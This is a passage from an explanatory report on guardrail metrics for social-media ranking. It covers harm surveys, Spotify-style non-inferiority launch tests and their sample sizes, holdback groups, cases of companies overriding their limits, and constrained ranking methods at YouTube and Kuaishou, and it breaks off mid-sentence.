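The comparison with a holdback group, users who had not received the changes that Instagram's community teams made in the first half of 2021, is more useful for choosing a guardrail. Users with the changes were less likely to report disturbing violent images or trouble posting, but more likely to report concerns about how Instagram used their data. No other issue showed a significant difference, even though the comparison tested half a year of changes together. The researchers had chosen sample sizes to detect a difference of one percentage point. If 5% of users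 experience a problem, a one-point rise means a fifth more cases, so the survey could easily miss a smaller but still serious increase.

Answers to the follow-up questions show which problems a feed's ranking could plausibly affect. Of those who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages, where feed ranking has little direct influence. A guardrail for the feed should concentrate on what people see there. It should also account for how often they see it, because a yes-or-no question cannot distinguish a user who saw one unwanted post from a user who saw ten. "Too many political posts" ranked 12th of the 22 issues by the share of people affected, but 7th once the researchers multiplied that share by frequency.

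Outsiders can run surveys of this kind without a platform's permission. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California, surveyed 1,965 American adults about the services they use. It recruits through the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel, as the Neely Center explains. The questions concern the past 28 days, and these were the results in 2023:

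| Experience on the service | Highest share of users | Lowest share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Something affected me negatively | Nextdoor, 26.1% | LinkedIn, 1.6% |
| Content I consider bad for the world | Twitter, 31.3% | FaceTime, 1.8% |
| Learned something useful or important | YouTube, 47.9% | Snapchat, 3.5% |
| Meaningful connection with others | Text messaging, 47.5% | Pinterest, 4.1% |

A service can do well on one question and badly on another. Pinterest had the second-highest share for learning something useful and the lowest for connection, a difference that a single score would hide.

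The index is good at comparing platforms but slow to show change. Motyl (2025), in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, found no significant change on any platform in the share of users who saw content they considered bad for the world. On X, the share was 33% by January 2025. The margins of error are several percentage points, far too wide to judge the effect of a single ranking change. The survey also covers only current users, so a platform can appear to improve because its unhappiest users have left. X lost more than a quarter of its American adult users over the period.

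### People whom the average hides

Suppose 2% of users are especially vulnerable to some kind of content. A change in ranking raises their weekly rate of bad experiences from 20% to 30%, while the rate for everyone else falls from 5% to 4.8%. The average across all users stays at 5.3%, so a guardrail on the average would not block the change, despite the harm to vulnerable users. Staff from different platforms disagreed about how common large differences between groups are. Several told Cunningham and colleagues that they often saw them between countries, between age groups, and between frequent and occasional users, while others thought they were rare.

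In Instagram's 2021 survey, 54.1% of people aged 13 to 15 had in the past week experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about, compared with 31.2% of those aged 45 or over. Among the 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts.

Figures for subgroups need particular care. Bejar told Zuckerberg that 21.8% of 13- to 15-year-olds had been the target of bullying in the past week. He explained in later notes that this was a percentage of those who had reported some bad experience, not of everyone that age. Instagram's slides give 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls, which is still serious. Age was also the survey's last question, which only 67.5% of respondents reached, and those who gave up may have differed from those who finished.

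*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments outside the United States require platforms to measure harm to at-risk groups and publish the results. But a platform often does not know who is at risk. To find users with eating disorders, for example, it would have to infer a medical condition from their behaviour, which many people would consider an invasion of privacy. Age and country are easier to use, and a platform can also measure harm separately among the users who see the most of a given kind of content.

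### Retention, satisfaction and well-being

Platforms already record retention for every user, so they need no extra data to measure it. Its first drawback is that it responds slowly. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, and a team that judged the change by its early effect on use would have dropped it. After three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of users without the change.

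Retention is also a poor measure of harm, because people return to services that treat them badly, especially if their friends are there. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a guardrail on visits would give no warning until the platform had wasted all of the user's benefit.

Some platforms look for earlier signs in particular kinds of engagement. Participants at the workshop thought that writing a long comment or bookmarking an item predicted retention better than a quick like. Moehring and colleagues likewise regard a long comment or a purchase as a clearer sign of what a user wants than passive scrolling. These distinctions may help a platform choose weights for its ranking formula, but people can also write long comments because they are angry.

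Platforms can ask users directly how satisfied they are, but the answers may barely change even after a major change to ranking. When Facebook rebuilt its ranking in 2018 around "meaningful social interactions", the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5% compared with a holdback group. Other changes generally had no significant effect on whether people thought Facebook cared about them, and an internal document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

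Broader outcomes are even harder to shift. Ranking changes typically alter measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. On a ten-point life-satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is less than a tenth of a point. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 changes and found no difference in well-being between those who received the changes and a group held back from them for six months. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

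This makes well-being a poor guardrail for launches. A launch test is far shorter than those studies, and the change being tested is usually much smaller. Work, health and family also affect well-being far more than the order of a feed does. Unless the sample is enormous, the test will find no significant harm even when there is some, so fifty changes in a row could pass even if together they made people worse off.

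Feeds may still affect well-being. The experiments leave out what ranking does to creators, and averages can conceal serious harm to a few people. Symptoms rose by 0.15 SD when an extension hid toxic posts, so larger effects are possible, though that intervention was far more drastic than an ordinary launch. Well-being is more useful as an occasional check in long holdback experiments. For everyday decisions, one platform advised that "a narrow scope works". Platforms can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but making teenagers happier in general is very hard.

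### Four tests for a guardrail metric

A guardrail metric should track the harm, change within the test period, be hard to game and measure something other than engagement. The rate at which users report posts, used earlier as a guardrail against the political jibe, is a good metric to check against these criteria because platforms already have the data.

A platform can check whether a metric tracks the harm by looking at past experiments in which it knows that one group had a worse feed, such as Facebook's experiment that removed quality terms from some users' ranking. If users in that group did not report more posts per view, the report rate is a doubtful guide. Although people report only 1% of bad experiences, the report rate can still track harm if that percentage is stable. But people who know that a comment breaks no rule have little reason to report it, so report rates probably work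 better for nudity than for insults like the one Bejar's daughter received.

The same archive of experiments can show whether the metric moves before a test ends. If a metric has never moved in a two-week test, passing such a test is no evidence that a change is safe. Report rates should pass this check, because a large platform records reports from all its users and can detect changes even in a rare action.

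User reports are easier to game than surveys. Groups can organise to report their opponents, and the product team can lower the report rate by moving the button to a less obvious place. Outsiders have less influence over surveys because the platform chooses whom to ask, but the team can still choose a question that favours its product. The platform should therefore fix the wording, the sample and the position of any button before the test starts, and preferably leave those decisions to people who gain nothing from the launch.

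The last test is whether the metric measures something other than engagement. A count of "conversations" may be only a count of comments. Predicted survey answers carry a similar risk, because the models that produce them often use engagement data as inputs. A platform can check by comparing items with the same predicted engagement. The metric adds information if it still separates the items users call worthwhile from the ones they regret. The rate at which users report content should pass, as long as the platform counts reports per view so that heavier use doesn't raise it.

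Report rates are therefore a reasonable way to detect a surge in content that users recognise as against the rules. To limit insults that break no rule, a platform would do better to ask a random sample of users whether anyone insulted them that week, even if detecting a difference takes a six-month holdback.

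## Setting limits and testing changes against them

Suppose a team has built a change that makes people reply to more posts, and the platform wants to know whether it would also expose them to more insults and other bad experiences. The platform regularly surveys random samples of users, and 10% currently say they had a bad experience in the past week. The team needs a rule for deciding from test results whether to launch the change.

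*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) compares guardrail metrics to the safety measures in clinical trials, where a new drug has to be safe as well as effective. The three work at Spotify, and their paper sets out the rule the company uses for its launches.

### The launch decision

In its basic form the procedure has five steps:

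1. Name the success metric, which the change should improve (here, replies), and the guardrail metrics, which it must not damage (here, the share of users with a bad experience).
2. Give each guardrail a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that the test may leave open. In this example it is 0.2 percentage points.
3. Calculate how many users the test needs, and fix its length.
4. Assign users at random to the new version or the current one.
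5. Ship the change only if the success metric is significantly better and every guardrail is significantly non-inferior, meaning that the data rule out a worsening as large as the margin.

Teams have to set the margins, which define what counts as a regression, before they see the results. Rydberg (2026) warns in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* that a team that waits will find a way to explain every regression away.

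Spotify's full rule also requires that no metric be significantly worse, including the one the team hoped to improve, and that the test pass checks on its own validity. One check compares the sizes of the two groups. If they differ by more than chance would explain, something has probably gone wrong, such as a new version that crashes before it records the user. Schultzberg and colleagues give the example of a change meant to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, in case the extra music replaces podcasts, and the team also monitors the share of users whose app crashes.

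A margin also needs to specify whether it is in percentage points or relative to the current value. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* describes a margin of "-1%" on the crash rate as allowing a rise of one percentage point. If 1% of users have a crash, a rise of one percentage point would double that share to 2%, whereas a relative rise of 1% would bring it only to 1.01%.

The main alternative to setting limits is to combine everything into one score, counting each bad experience as equal to a set number of replies, and ship any change that raises the score. This avoids the abrupt cutoff that a limit creates. Under a margin of 0.2 points, a harm of 0.19 doesn't count against a change, while a harm of 0.21 rules it out however large the benefit, which is hard to justify. But a single score needs an agreed weight for each harm. Schultzberg and colleagues note that designing one takes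 long research and strong agreement within the company, and that experimenters can struggle to interpret the result. Limits may be easier to agree on, because people can accept that insults should not rise noticeably without deciding how many replies an insult is worth.

### "No significant harm" and harm ruled out

Many teams launch a change unless a guardrail metric gets significantly worse. Spotify recommends this rule as a starting point for teams new to guardrails, because they don't have to choose a margin. It catches obvious damage but can miss harm if the test is too small.

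The table shows four possible results for the bad-experience question, with changes in percentage points. The range is a 90% confidence interval, so each end is the bound that a one-sided 5% test would use.

| Answers per group | Measured increase | Range | Significant harm? | Harm of 0.2 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.50 | −0.50 to 1.50 | No | No |
| 278,000 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | No | No |
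| 278,000 | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.15 | No | Yes |
| 2,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |

A team that got the first result could truthfully report no significant increase in bad experiences, even though the data are compatible with an increase of 1.5 points, more than seven times the margin. If the true increase were half a point, a test of this size would fail to detect it about four times in five.

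The two rules also give teams opposite incentives. If a team may launch whenever it finds no significant harm, a smaller test makes a launch easier. The non-inferiority rule gives a team that believes in its change a reason to collect more data, because with 5,000 answers per group, even a harmless change would pass less than one time in ten.

The last row shows the opposite disagreement. The change almost certainly does some harm, but less than the platform said it would tolerate. The basic procedure would allow it, while Spotify's full rule would block it because a guardrail metric is significantly worse. With very large samples, even small harms can be statistically significant, so the full rule comes close to banning any harm the platform can detect.

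### What a margin costs in data

The number of answers needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / m²

Here p is the current rate of bad experiences and m is the margin. The value of z₁ sets the risk of passing a harmful change. For a one-sided 5% test it is 1.645, which means that a change whose true harm equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing. The value of z₂ sets the power, which for a guardrail is the chance that a change with no effect on the guardrail passes. For 80% power it is 0.842. With a rate of 10% and a margin of 0.2 points, the sum is:

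n = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.002² ≈ 278,000

Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed. The last column below shows how many people each margin represents on a platform with 100 million weekly users.

| Margin (percentage points) | Answers per group | Extra people with a bad experience each week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,100 | 1,000,000 |
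| 0.5 | 44,500 | 500,000 |
| 0.2 | 278,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,113,000 | 100,000 |

These figures are for completed answers, so if one user in ten responds, a margin of 0.2 points requires inviting about 2.8 million people in each group. Even Instagram's large 2021 survey of bad experiences had at most about 55,000 answers on any one issue.

Rydberg says that using data on the same users from before the experiment can cut the required sample by about half. This probably helps less with surveys than with crashes or listening time, because few survey respondents will have answered the same question before.

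Rarer harms are harder to protect against because ruling out the same proportional rise takes more survey answers. Suppose a platform sets every margin at 2% of the current rate, which is 0.2 points when the rate is 10%. The Indian Express reports in *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing unwanted nude images* that, among users aged 13 to 15 in the 2021 survey, 19% had seen nudity or sexual images they did not want to see and about 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. By the formula above, a guardrail would need about 132,000 answers per group for the unwanted images and about 356,000 for self-harm, all from users of that age. For a harm that affects 1% of people, it would need about 3 million. A platform that cannot collect that many answers has to accept a larger proportional rise in rare and severe harms, or protect users from them in some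 other way.

To detect a change of 0.03 standard deviations (SD) in a measure such as well-being or affective polarisation, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, a platform needs about 17,400 people per group. A two-sided test is sensible because a change meant to help can do harm, as when hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression. This sample is smaller than the one needed for bad experiences only because the change to be detected is larger. A rise in the rate of bad experiences from 10% to 10.2% is less than 0.007 SD. An effect of 0.03 SD would be big for one launch, because even major ranking changes usually move such attitudes by less than 0.05 SD over months. Detecting 0.01 SD would take about 157,000 people per group.

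Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform suggested asking users about their last session when they reopen the app. The question covers more than a single post, and a ranking change should affect the answers more readily than it affects users' general well-being.

### Several guardrails at once

Few platforms would be content with one guardrail. Suppose the team adds questions on misinformation, unwanted nudity, bullying and regretted time, and plans for 80% power on each of the five. If the change affects none of them and the results are independent, the chance that all five pass is:

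0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Two in three harmless changes would fail. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that with ten guardrails, a harmless change has less than an 11% chance of passing them all. A team that keeps seeing good changes fail for no reason will soon conclude that the guardrails are unreliable, and will be more likely to ignore the next failure, even though it may be real.

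Their correction is to plan each test for more power. If β is the acceptable risk of wrongly rejecting a good change and G is the number of guardrails, each guardrail and each success metric needs a power of:

1 − β/(G + 1)

The extra 1 is for the success metric, which must also pass. With five guardrails and β = 0.2, each test needs 96.7% power, which gives a good change at least an 80% chance of passing all six tests, whether or not the metrics are independent. This requires nearly twice as much data. In the running example, each group needs about 545,000 answers instead of 278,000. Spotify's full rule needs slightly more than that, because its additional checks can also block a good change by chance.

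The 5% level on each guardrail needs no correction for the number of guardrails, because a change must pass all of them. If a change makes bullying worse by the full margin, it has a 5% chance of passing the guardrail on bullying, and adding four more guardrails cannot raise that chance. Success metrics do need a correction when an improvement in any one of them is enough for a launch, because each extra metric adds another chance of succeeding by luck. A team with four such metrics should therefore test each at 1.25%.

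In the paper's non-inferiority tests, the 5% level limits the risk of accepting a change that harms users by more than the margin, while higher power lowers the risk of rejecting a good change. A company that skips the power correction will therefore reject too many harmless changes, but the non-inferiority tests will not let more harmful ones through. This is easy to get the wrong way round, because Spotify tells general readers that the correction preserves the power to detect a regression on each guardrail.

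### Twenty clean launches

Each launch test compares a new version with the current one, which already includes all the earlier launches. If twenty launches in a row each raised the share of users with a bad experience in a week by the permitted 0.2 points, that share would rise from 10% to 14%, even though every launch stayed within the limit.

That worst case is unlikely because a change that does harm equal to the margin passes only 5% of the time. Smaller harms are more dangerous because they pass more often. Suppose a platform tests 60 changes that each raise replies and add 0.1 points to the rate of bad experiences. With 278,000 answers per group, about a third will pass the guardrail. After those twenty or so launches, the rate is about 12%. A large company could plausibly test that many changes. According to Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, its teams ran 520 experiments in one year on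 the home screen of the mobile app alone.

Adding up the launch test results would not reveal the problem, because the changes that pass are the ones whose measured harm happened to come out low. In this example, the twenty changes that passed would show an average increase of about 0.014 points in their tests, or roughly 0.3 points in total, when the true total is 2.

Stricter margins are also impractical. To guarantee that twenty launches together add no more than 0.2 points, the platform would have to give each launch a margin of 0.01 points. Each test would then need about 111 million answers per group.

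A holdback group solves this more efficiently. The platform keeps a random set of users on the old version for months, then compares them with users who received every change. About 3,000 answers per group are enough to detect a rise of 2 points, even though none of the twenty launch tests could detect its own share of that rise. Spotify says its search team holds back a set of users from all product changes each quarter, then runs a single experiment on them at the end of the quarter to measure the combined effect. It calls the alternative of summing the separate estimates "simple and naive".

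The platform should also set a margin for the holdback and decide in advance what happens if the total exceeds it. A margin of half a point for six months' work would require 44,500 answers per group. If the launches together exceed the margin, the team has to find out which are responsible, perhaps by withdrawing them in batches. This is tedious, which is another reason to keep the launch tests, since they limit the damage any single change can do.

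The length of a holdback matters because some effects take time to appear, as they did when Facebook removed quality terms from some users' ranking. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms run holdbacks of 12 months or more continuously, publish the aggregate results and let an independent third party audit them. Running them continuously also guards against gradual drift. If a company starts a new holdback every quarter and discards the old one, it measures each quarter only against the one before, so a rise of half a point per quarter can add up to 2 points in a year without breaking any limit.

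Holdbacks still don't measure the changes creators make in response to ranking, and their surveys don't reach users who have left. Users in the holdback also go without improvements, including some that may affect their safety, so a platform should give them urgent protections anyway, even though this makes the comparison less complete.

### What Spotify's 42% means

Rydberg writes that Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions. Some guardrails, such as app stability and core engagement, are compulsory for every experiment, while others apply only to one part of the product. The system adds them automatically, so teams cannot forget to include them.

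If 42% is the share of experiments that guardrails stopped, they do a great deal of work. But Spotify describes the figure in several ways:

- Rydberg also describes the 42% as changes that "either didn't improve the target metric or degraded something else".
- *What is a Guardrail Metric?* likewise includes experiments in which the success metric did not improve.
- Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* speaks of 42% of launched experiments, which teams roll back to prevent regressions in secondary metrics.
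- Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* takes the figure to mean that nearly half of the changes that improve the target metric also cause harm.

These are different quantities, and a change that fails to help is not evidence that guardrails work. Several of the descriptions also come from pages that promote Confidence, the testing software that Spotify sells. Other figures are easier to interpret. Two parts of the company run about 80% of its experiments, and Spotify reports that around 12% of experiments there find an improvement with no sign of regression, while around 64% produce a result clear enough to inform a decision. The 64% excludes experiments that found no effect and had too little data on even one metric.

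Spotify's 42% refers to regressions such as shorter sessions, more crashes and lower retention, not to social harm. Session length and retention measure use, so the guardrails partly protect engagement. A change that helped people stop listening when they had had enough could fail the guardrails, even though it would make users better off in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

Spotify's record shows that a large company can make guardrails compulsory across hundreds of teams and act on them routinely. Whether the guardrails prevent harm to users depends on which metrics the company chooses. Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?* acknowledges that an automatic system doesn't catch regressions in metrics that nobody remembered to monitor.

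### Who sets the margin

A team can calculate how much data it needs to test for a margin of 0.2 points, but somebody has to decide whether another 200,000 people a week with a bad experience is acceptable, and then hold to that decision when a profitable change fails. Under Schultzberg and colleagues' rule, a change ships "if and only if" it meets the conditions. Rydberg describes a looser practice. When the success metric improves and a guardrail gets worse, the team makes a judgement call after asking how large and how lasting the regression is. That is reasonable when a guardrail is a poor proxy, but it also lets a team under pressure abandon its limit.

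Facebook provides the best-documented case. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that a team trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and ranked those posts lower. In early tests, people saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a version that demoted more posts but less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first had but did not reduce sessions.

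Sessions were in effect the guardrail, with a margin close to zero, and the team reduced harm only as far as that guardrail allowed. A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. The summary nevertheless states explicitly why the team changed course. A fall in sessions may mean that users are losing something they value, so it deserves some weight. But an early fall is weak evidence of that, as YouTube found when it demoted tabloid-style videos.

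Meta, Facebook's parent company, has used the word "guardrail" in this reversed sense. Horwitz (2025), reporting for Reuters on internal documents, found that in the first half of 2025 the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The allowance also had to cover honest advertisements that the team blocked by mistake. Meta said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The case concerns advertising rather than the ranking of posts, but here too the company set a number to protect its business and none to protect the people who lose money to scams.

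The evidence from court cases and former staff is more contested. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports that a former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland that core metrics led the company to reject a proposal to switch on Instagram's break reminder by default. Jacobs, in *Meta shut down an internal study*, describes a filing in which American school districts claim more broadly that concern about user growth often blocked internal tests of more restrictive features for teenagers. Meta says the plaintiffs take its documents out of context and calls its safeguards for teenagers broadly effective.

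Meta has also been accused of loosening limits already in force. In a BBC investigation republished by MyJoyOnline, an engineer said senior managers had told him to allow more "borderline" harmful material, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories, so that the company could compete with TikTok. He recalled being told that this was because the share price was falling. SigmaLive's *Whistleblowers warn of social media algorithm risks* reports that the instruction went to teams that had been working to limit such posts. *How Meta and TikTok turn user rage into revenue* (Lapienyte, 2026) reports that the platforms deny wrongdoing and say they do not amplify harmful content.

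These cases do not show how often companies override their limits, because nearly all concern one company, and a limit that a company respects is unlikely to lead to a leak or a lawsuit. Money is also not always the motive for overriding a limit. Two people told Roose and colleagues that Facebook's policy staff restricted a tool for demoting posts that attract hateful comments, because the tool would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. A Facebook executive disputed this and said the tool could have punished publishers unfairly for what their followers wrote.

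The cases suggest that limits are likely to fail through generous margins and easily approved exceptions. Moehring and colleagues observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which gives a team that sets its own margins an incentive to make them generous. A platform can have people whose pay does not depend on engagement set the margins, and require a named executive to sign any exception. The record of each exception should state the estimated harm in numbers of people, because an executive may find it easier to approve harm described as 0.3 percentage points than as 300,000 users.

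## Building limits into the ranking formula

A platform can use a launch test only to decide whether to accept or reject a finished change. It can also write limits into the ranking formula, so that the system gives up some engagement wherever it would otherwise break a limit. In this approach, called constrained optimisation, engineers maximise a primary metric, such as viewing time, while keeping each secondary metric within its limit.

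### A limit and its price

Suppose the video service with two slots and four videos now requires the mean probability of a bad experience across the videos on the screen to be at most 0.07. The four videos make six possible pairs.

| Pair | Expected minutes | Mean probability of a bad experience | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage clip and rumour | 13 | 0.110 | No |
| Outrage clip and comedy | 12 | 0.070 | Yes |
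| Outrage clip and tutorial | 11 | 0.065 | Yes |
| Rumour and comedy | 11 | 0.060 | Yes |
| Rumour and tutorial | 10 | 0.055 | Yes |
| Comedy and tutorial | 9 | 0.015 | Yes |

The best permitted pair is the outrage clip and the comedy, which costs the service one minute of viewing.

A service that fills ten slots from a thousand candidates cannot check every combination. It can instead give each video its own score and show the highest:

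score = predicted minutes − λ × probability of a bad experience

The multiplier λ is the number of minutes the service will give up to avoid one expected bad experience. When λ is zero, the formula still picks the outrage clip and the rumour. The comedy replaces the rumour once 5 − 0.02λ exceeds 6 − 0.10λ, which happens when λ passes 12.5. The pair then stays the same until λ reaches about 27, when the tutorial replaces the outrage clip.

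A platform can set a limit on how much harm it will accept, which then determines the penalty for harm in the ranking formula. Alternatively, it can fix the penalty based on how much it values avoiding harm, and the amount of harm will then depend on the videos available. If people start uploading more outrage clips, harm will rise under a fixed penalty, whereas keeping harm within a limit will require a higher penalty.

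A limit and a penalty can select different pairs for a single screen. Under a limit of 0.06, the best pair is the rumour and the comedy, but no penalty weight selects that pair. Over many such screens, a platform can do better by mixing pairs. If it shows the outrage clip and the comedy on nine screens out of eleven, and the comedy and the tutorial on the other two, the mean probability is 0.06 and the average viewing time is about 11.5 minutes, compared with 11 for the rumour and the comedy.

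A limit on the average also lets the outrage clip stay. Its probability of 0.12 is far above 0.07, but the comedy's 0.02 offsets it, even though the harmless video doesn't help a user whom the clip upsets. To remove the clip, the service could apply the limit of 0.07 to each video separately. That would leave the comedy and the tutorial, and reduce viewing by another 3 minutes, to 9.

Both kinds of limit depend on the model's predictions of harm. If the model underestimated the risk of the outrage clip and the rumour by half, the original pair would pass with a predicted mean of 0.055, although the true mean would still be 0.11. An optimiser tends to select videos with such errors, because harmful but engaging videos pass the limit when the model underestimates their harm.

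### How YouTube sets the weights

The price that just meets a limit changes whenever engineers retrain a model or users change their habits. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe how YouTube keeps its prices up to date with a system called Automated Constraint Targeting. It works in four steps:

1. On a small fraction of requests, YouTube puts two randomly chosen candidates in prominent positions and records how users respond. It needs random pairs because its ordinary logs mostly cover videos that the current formula favours.
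2. For a trial set of weights, the system works out which video in each pair would score higher. It then averages the secondary metric, such as the share of videos liked, over these winners. This estimates the effect of the weights without a live test.
3. The system tries a grid of weights, discards any that miss a threshold, and keeps the set with the smallest sum of squares. Small weights keep the ranking close to the original one. If the original ranking already meets a threshold, the weight for that metric is zero.
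4. The system exports the new formula and repeats the process regularly, for example every day. It does this separately for the live version and for each version under test.

The second and third steps can be tried on the six possible pairs of the four videos. With no weight on bad experiences, the winners' mean probability of a bad experience is 0.097. A weight of 13 lowers it to 0.083 and a weight of 21 to 0.067, so a search through whole-number weights would choose 21 to meet a limit of 0.07. The two-slot screen needed a weight of only 13. A contest between two random videos is a rough model of a real screen, so YouTube had to check its estimates against live results. Across 100 past tests, the estimated and actual changes in one secondary metric had a correlation of 0.82.

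The researchers tested the system with a version of a ranking model that they knew would lower that metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with the old fixed weight and by 2.25% with automatic weights, about one-sixth as much. The smaller drop was still more than the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves the metric. A second metric, which governs how different video formats rank, rose by 0.39% with the fixed weight, although the researchers describe the modified version as lowering it. It barely moved with automatic weights.

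This is good evidence that a very large platform can hold a chosen metric roughly steady while its models change, but it doesn't show that harm fell. Chang and colleagues describe the first metric only as "a video property". They don't report whether users' experience changed, or how much the automatic weights reduced performance on the primary objective.

The method guards against gradual drift over many launches, as long as YouTube keeps the threshold the same. Setting weights separately for each experiment also makes comparisons fairer, because a new model can't appear better by letting a secondary metric get worse. But the method needs a metric that it can score for each video. A platform could use it to limit predicted reports or low-quality videos. To limit the share of users who say that someone insulted them last week, the platform would need a substitute metric that it can score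 for each item.

### A gate on quick reactions

Automated Constraint Targeting looks for the right weights, but some goals may need a different kind of formula. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* tested 2,083 sets of weights in its simulation of X. Of these, 74.3% gave tweets linking to low-credibility sites more exposure relative to tweets linking to high-credibility ones. Even ignoring likes and reposts altogether achieved only 6.9% of the reduction that the researchers obtained with their gate, which multiplies the usual weighted sum by a number between 0 and 1:

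gated score = weighted sum × 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − θ)/k))

Here, s is the part of the sum that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and k sets how gradually the gate opens. A tweet exactly at the threshold keeps half its score. A tweet well below it loses nearly all of its score, however many likes the model predicts.

In the simulation, a threshold of 2 reduced low-credibility tweets' share of total exposure by 8.1% and raised high-credibility tweets' share by 6.4%. In the main test, however, the gate cut the scores of 47.3% of high-credibility tweets by more than half, compared with 63.4% of low-credibility ones. Low-credibility tweets in the data had also received only about a third as many impressions on average as high-credibility ones, so the gate widens an existing difference.

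The researchers expect no loss of engagement, partly because the top tenth of tweets is the same with and without the gate. This could also mean that the gate has little effect. The simulation gives each tweet exposure in proportion to its score, whereas a user of X sees about the top hundredth of the candidates. If the gate mainly reorders the middle of the list, many users might notice no difference, and only a live test could settle this.

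The gate also does not identify falsehoods. In a set of 400 tweets whose claims a language model had rated, the gate did not demote the misleading ones more than the rest. Tweets to which X's users had attached fact-checking notes relied less on quick reactions than similar tweets without notes. Adding a text classifier with a small weight did push misleading tweets down further, but the researchers trained it on only those 400 tweets and present it as a proof of concept.

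A gate that counts every reply as thoughtful would almost remove the holiday photo and leave the political jibe on top. Replies contribute 0.05 to the photo's score and 0.30 to the jibe's. With a threshold of 0.15 and k at 0.05, the gate cuts the photo's score from 0.168 to 0.020, but the jibe's only from 0.248 to 0.236.

### Limits over a whole session

The formulas so far score items for a single screen, but each video also affects how long the user stays and what they do next. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its total reward over a sequence of choices. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, add limits to such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company:

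maximise E[V₁] subject to E[Vᵢ] ≥ Cᵢ for every other response i

V₁ is the total watch time over a session, with later videos counting for slightly less. Each Vᵢ is the total of another response, such as likes or shares, and Cᵢ is the minimum the platform will accept.

Cai and colleagues found two problems with giving each of these responses a weight and adding them into one reward. Every view produces some watch time, but in the public dataset they used, people liked 1.61% of the videos and marked only 0.048% with "hate", about one in 2,100. A model that predicts the combined reward therefore learns mostly about watch time and little about the rarer responses. Finding good weights is also slow, because there are several to set and each attempt requires retraining the system.

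They therefore first train a separate recommender for each secondary response, then train the main one to maximise watch time while keeping its choices close to those the others would make. The table compares each method's performance on past data with that of a model that imitates the recommendations in the dataset.

| Method | Watch time | "Hate" marks |
|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | +1.70% | +28.1% |
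| Prices, with a separate prediction for each response | +1.14% | −8.5% |
| Search for a balance that favours no response | −7.4% | −57.0% |
| Two-stage method | +2.23% | −18.8% |

The results for the combined reward show that putting a penalty in the formula is not enough. Hate marks rose by more than a quarter, even though the method treated hate as one of the responses to control. Predicting each response separately reversed the increase, with a small loss of watch time.

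These figures are estimates from logged behaviour. In the live test, the secondary goal was to increase interactions. Compared with Kuaishou's existing ranking, the two-stage method raised watch time by 0.38%, shares by 3.4% and downloads by 1.7%, while comments fell by 0.6%. These are all measures of engagement, so the live test provides no evidence about harm. The method also replaces the minimums with a requirement to stay close to the other recommenders, so a platform that used it to control harm would still have to measure whether harm stayed within the limit.

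### Users with the most exposure

Suppose the service shows the outrage clip and the comedy on every screen, and that 90% of users see one screen a day while the other 10% see twenty. Each screen brings 0.14 expected bad experiences, or 0.07 per video, which is exactly the limit. Light users average 0.14 bad experiences a day, and heavy users average 2.8. The mean across all users is about 0.4, far below the heavy users' average.

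A platform can limit the total for the most exposed users with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the average outcome among the worst-off share of cases. Here, it is 2.8 for the worst-off tenth. If the platform capped CVaR at 1, it could show a heavy user the outrage clip on at most three of their twenty daily screens, provided it showed the comedy and the tutorial on the rest. Light users' feeds could stay the same.

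According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Singh and colleagues applied this idea to a recommender that maximises positive feedback while using CVaR to constrain cumulative exposure to health risk. The constraint probably lowers average performance. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) tested the general approach on personalised advertisements, and the constrained systems earned fewer clicks on average but did better in the worst cases. A bad case in that test was a customer who clicked very little, so the result does not show that the approach protects anyone from harm.

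Heavy use is only one reason for concern, since a single video can hurt someone in a crisis. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a penalty that grows with the user's vulnerability:

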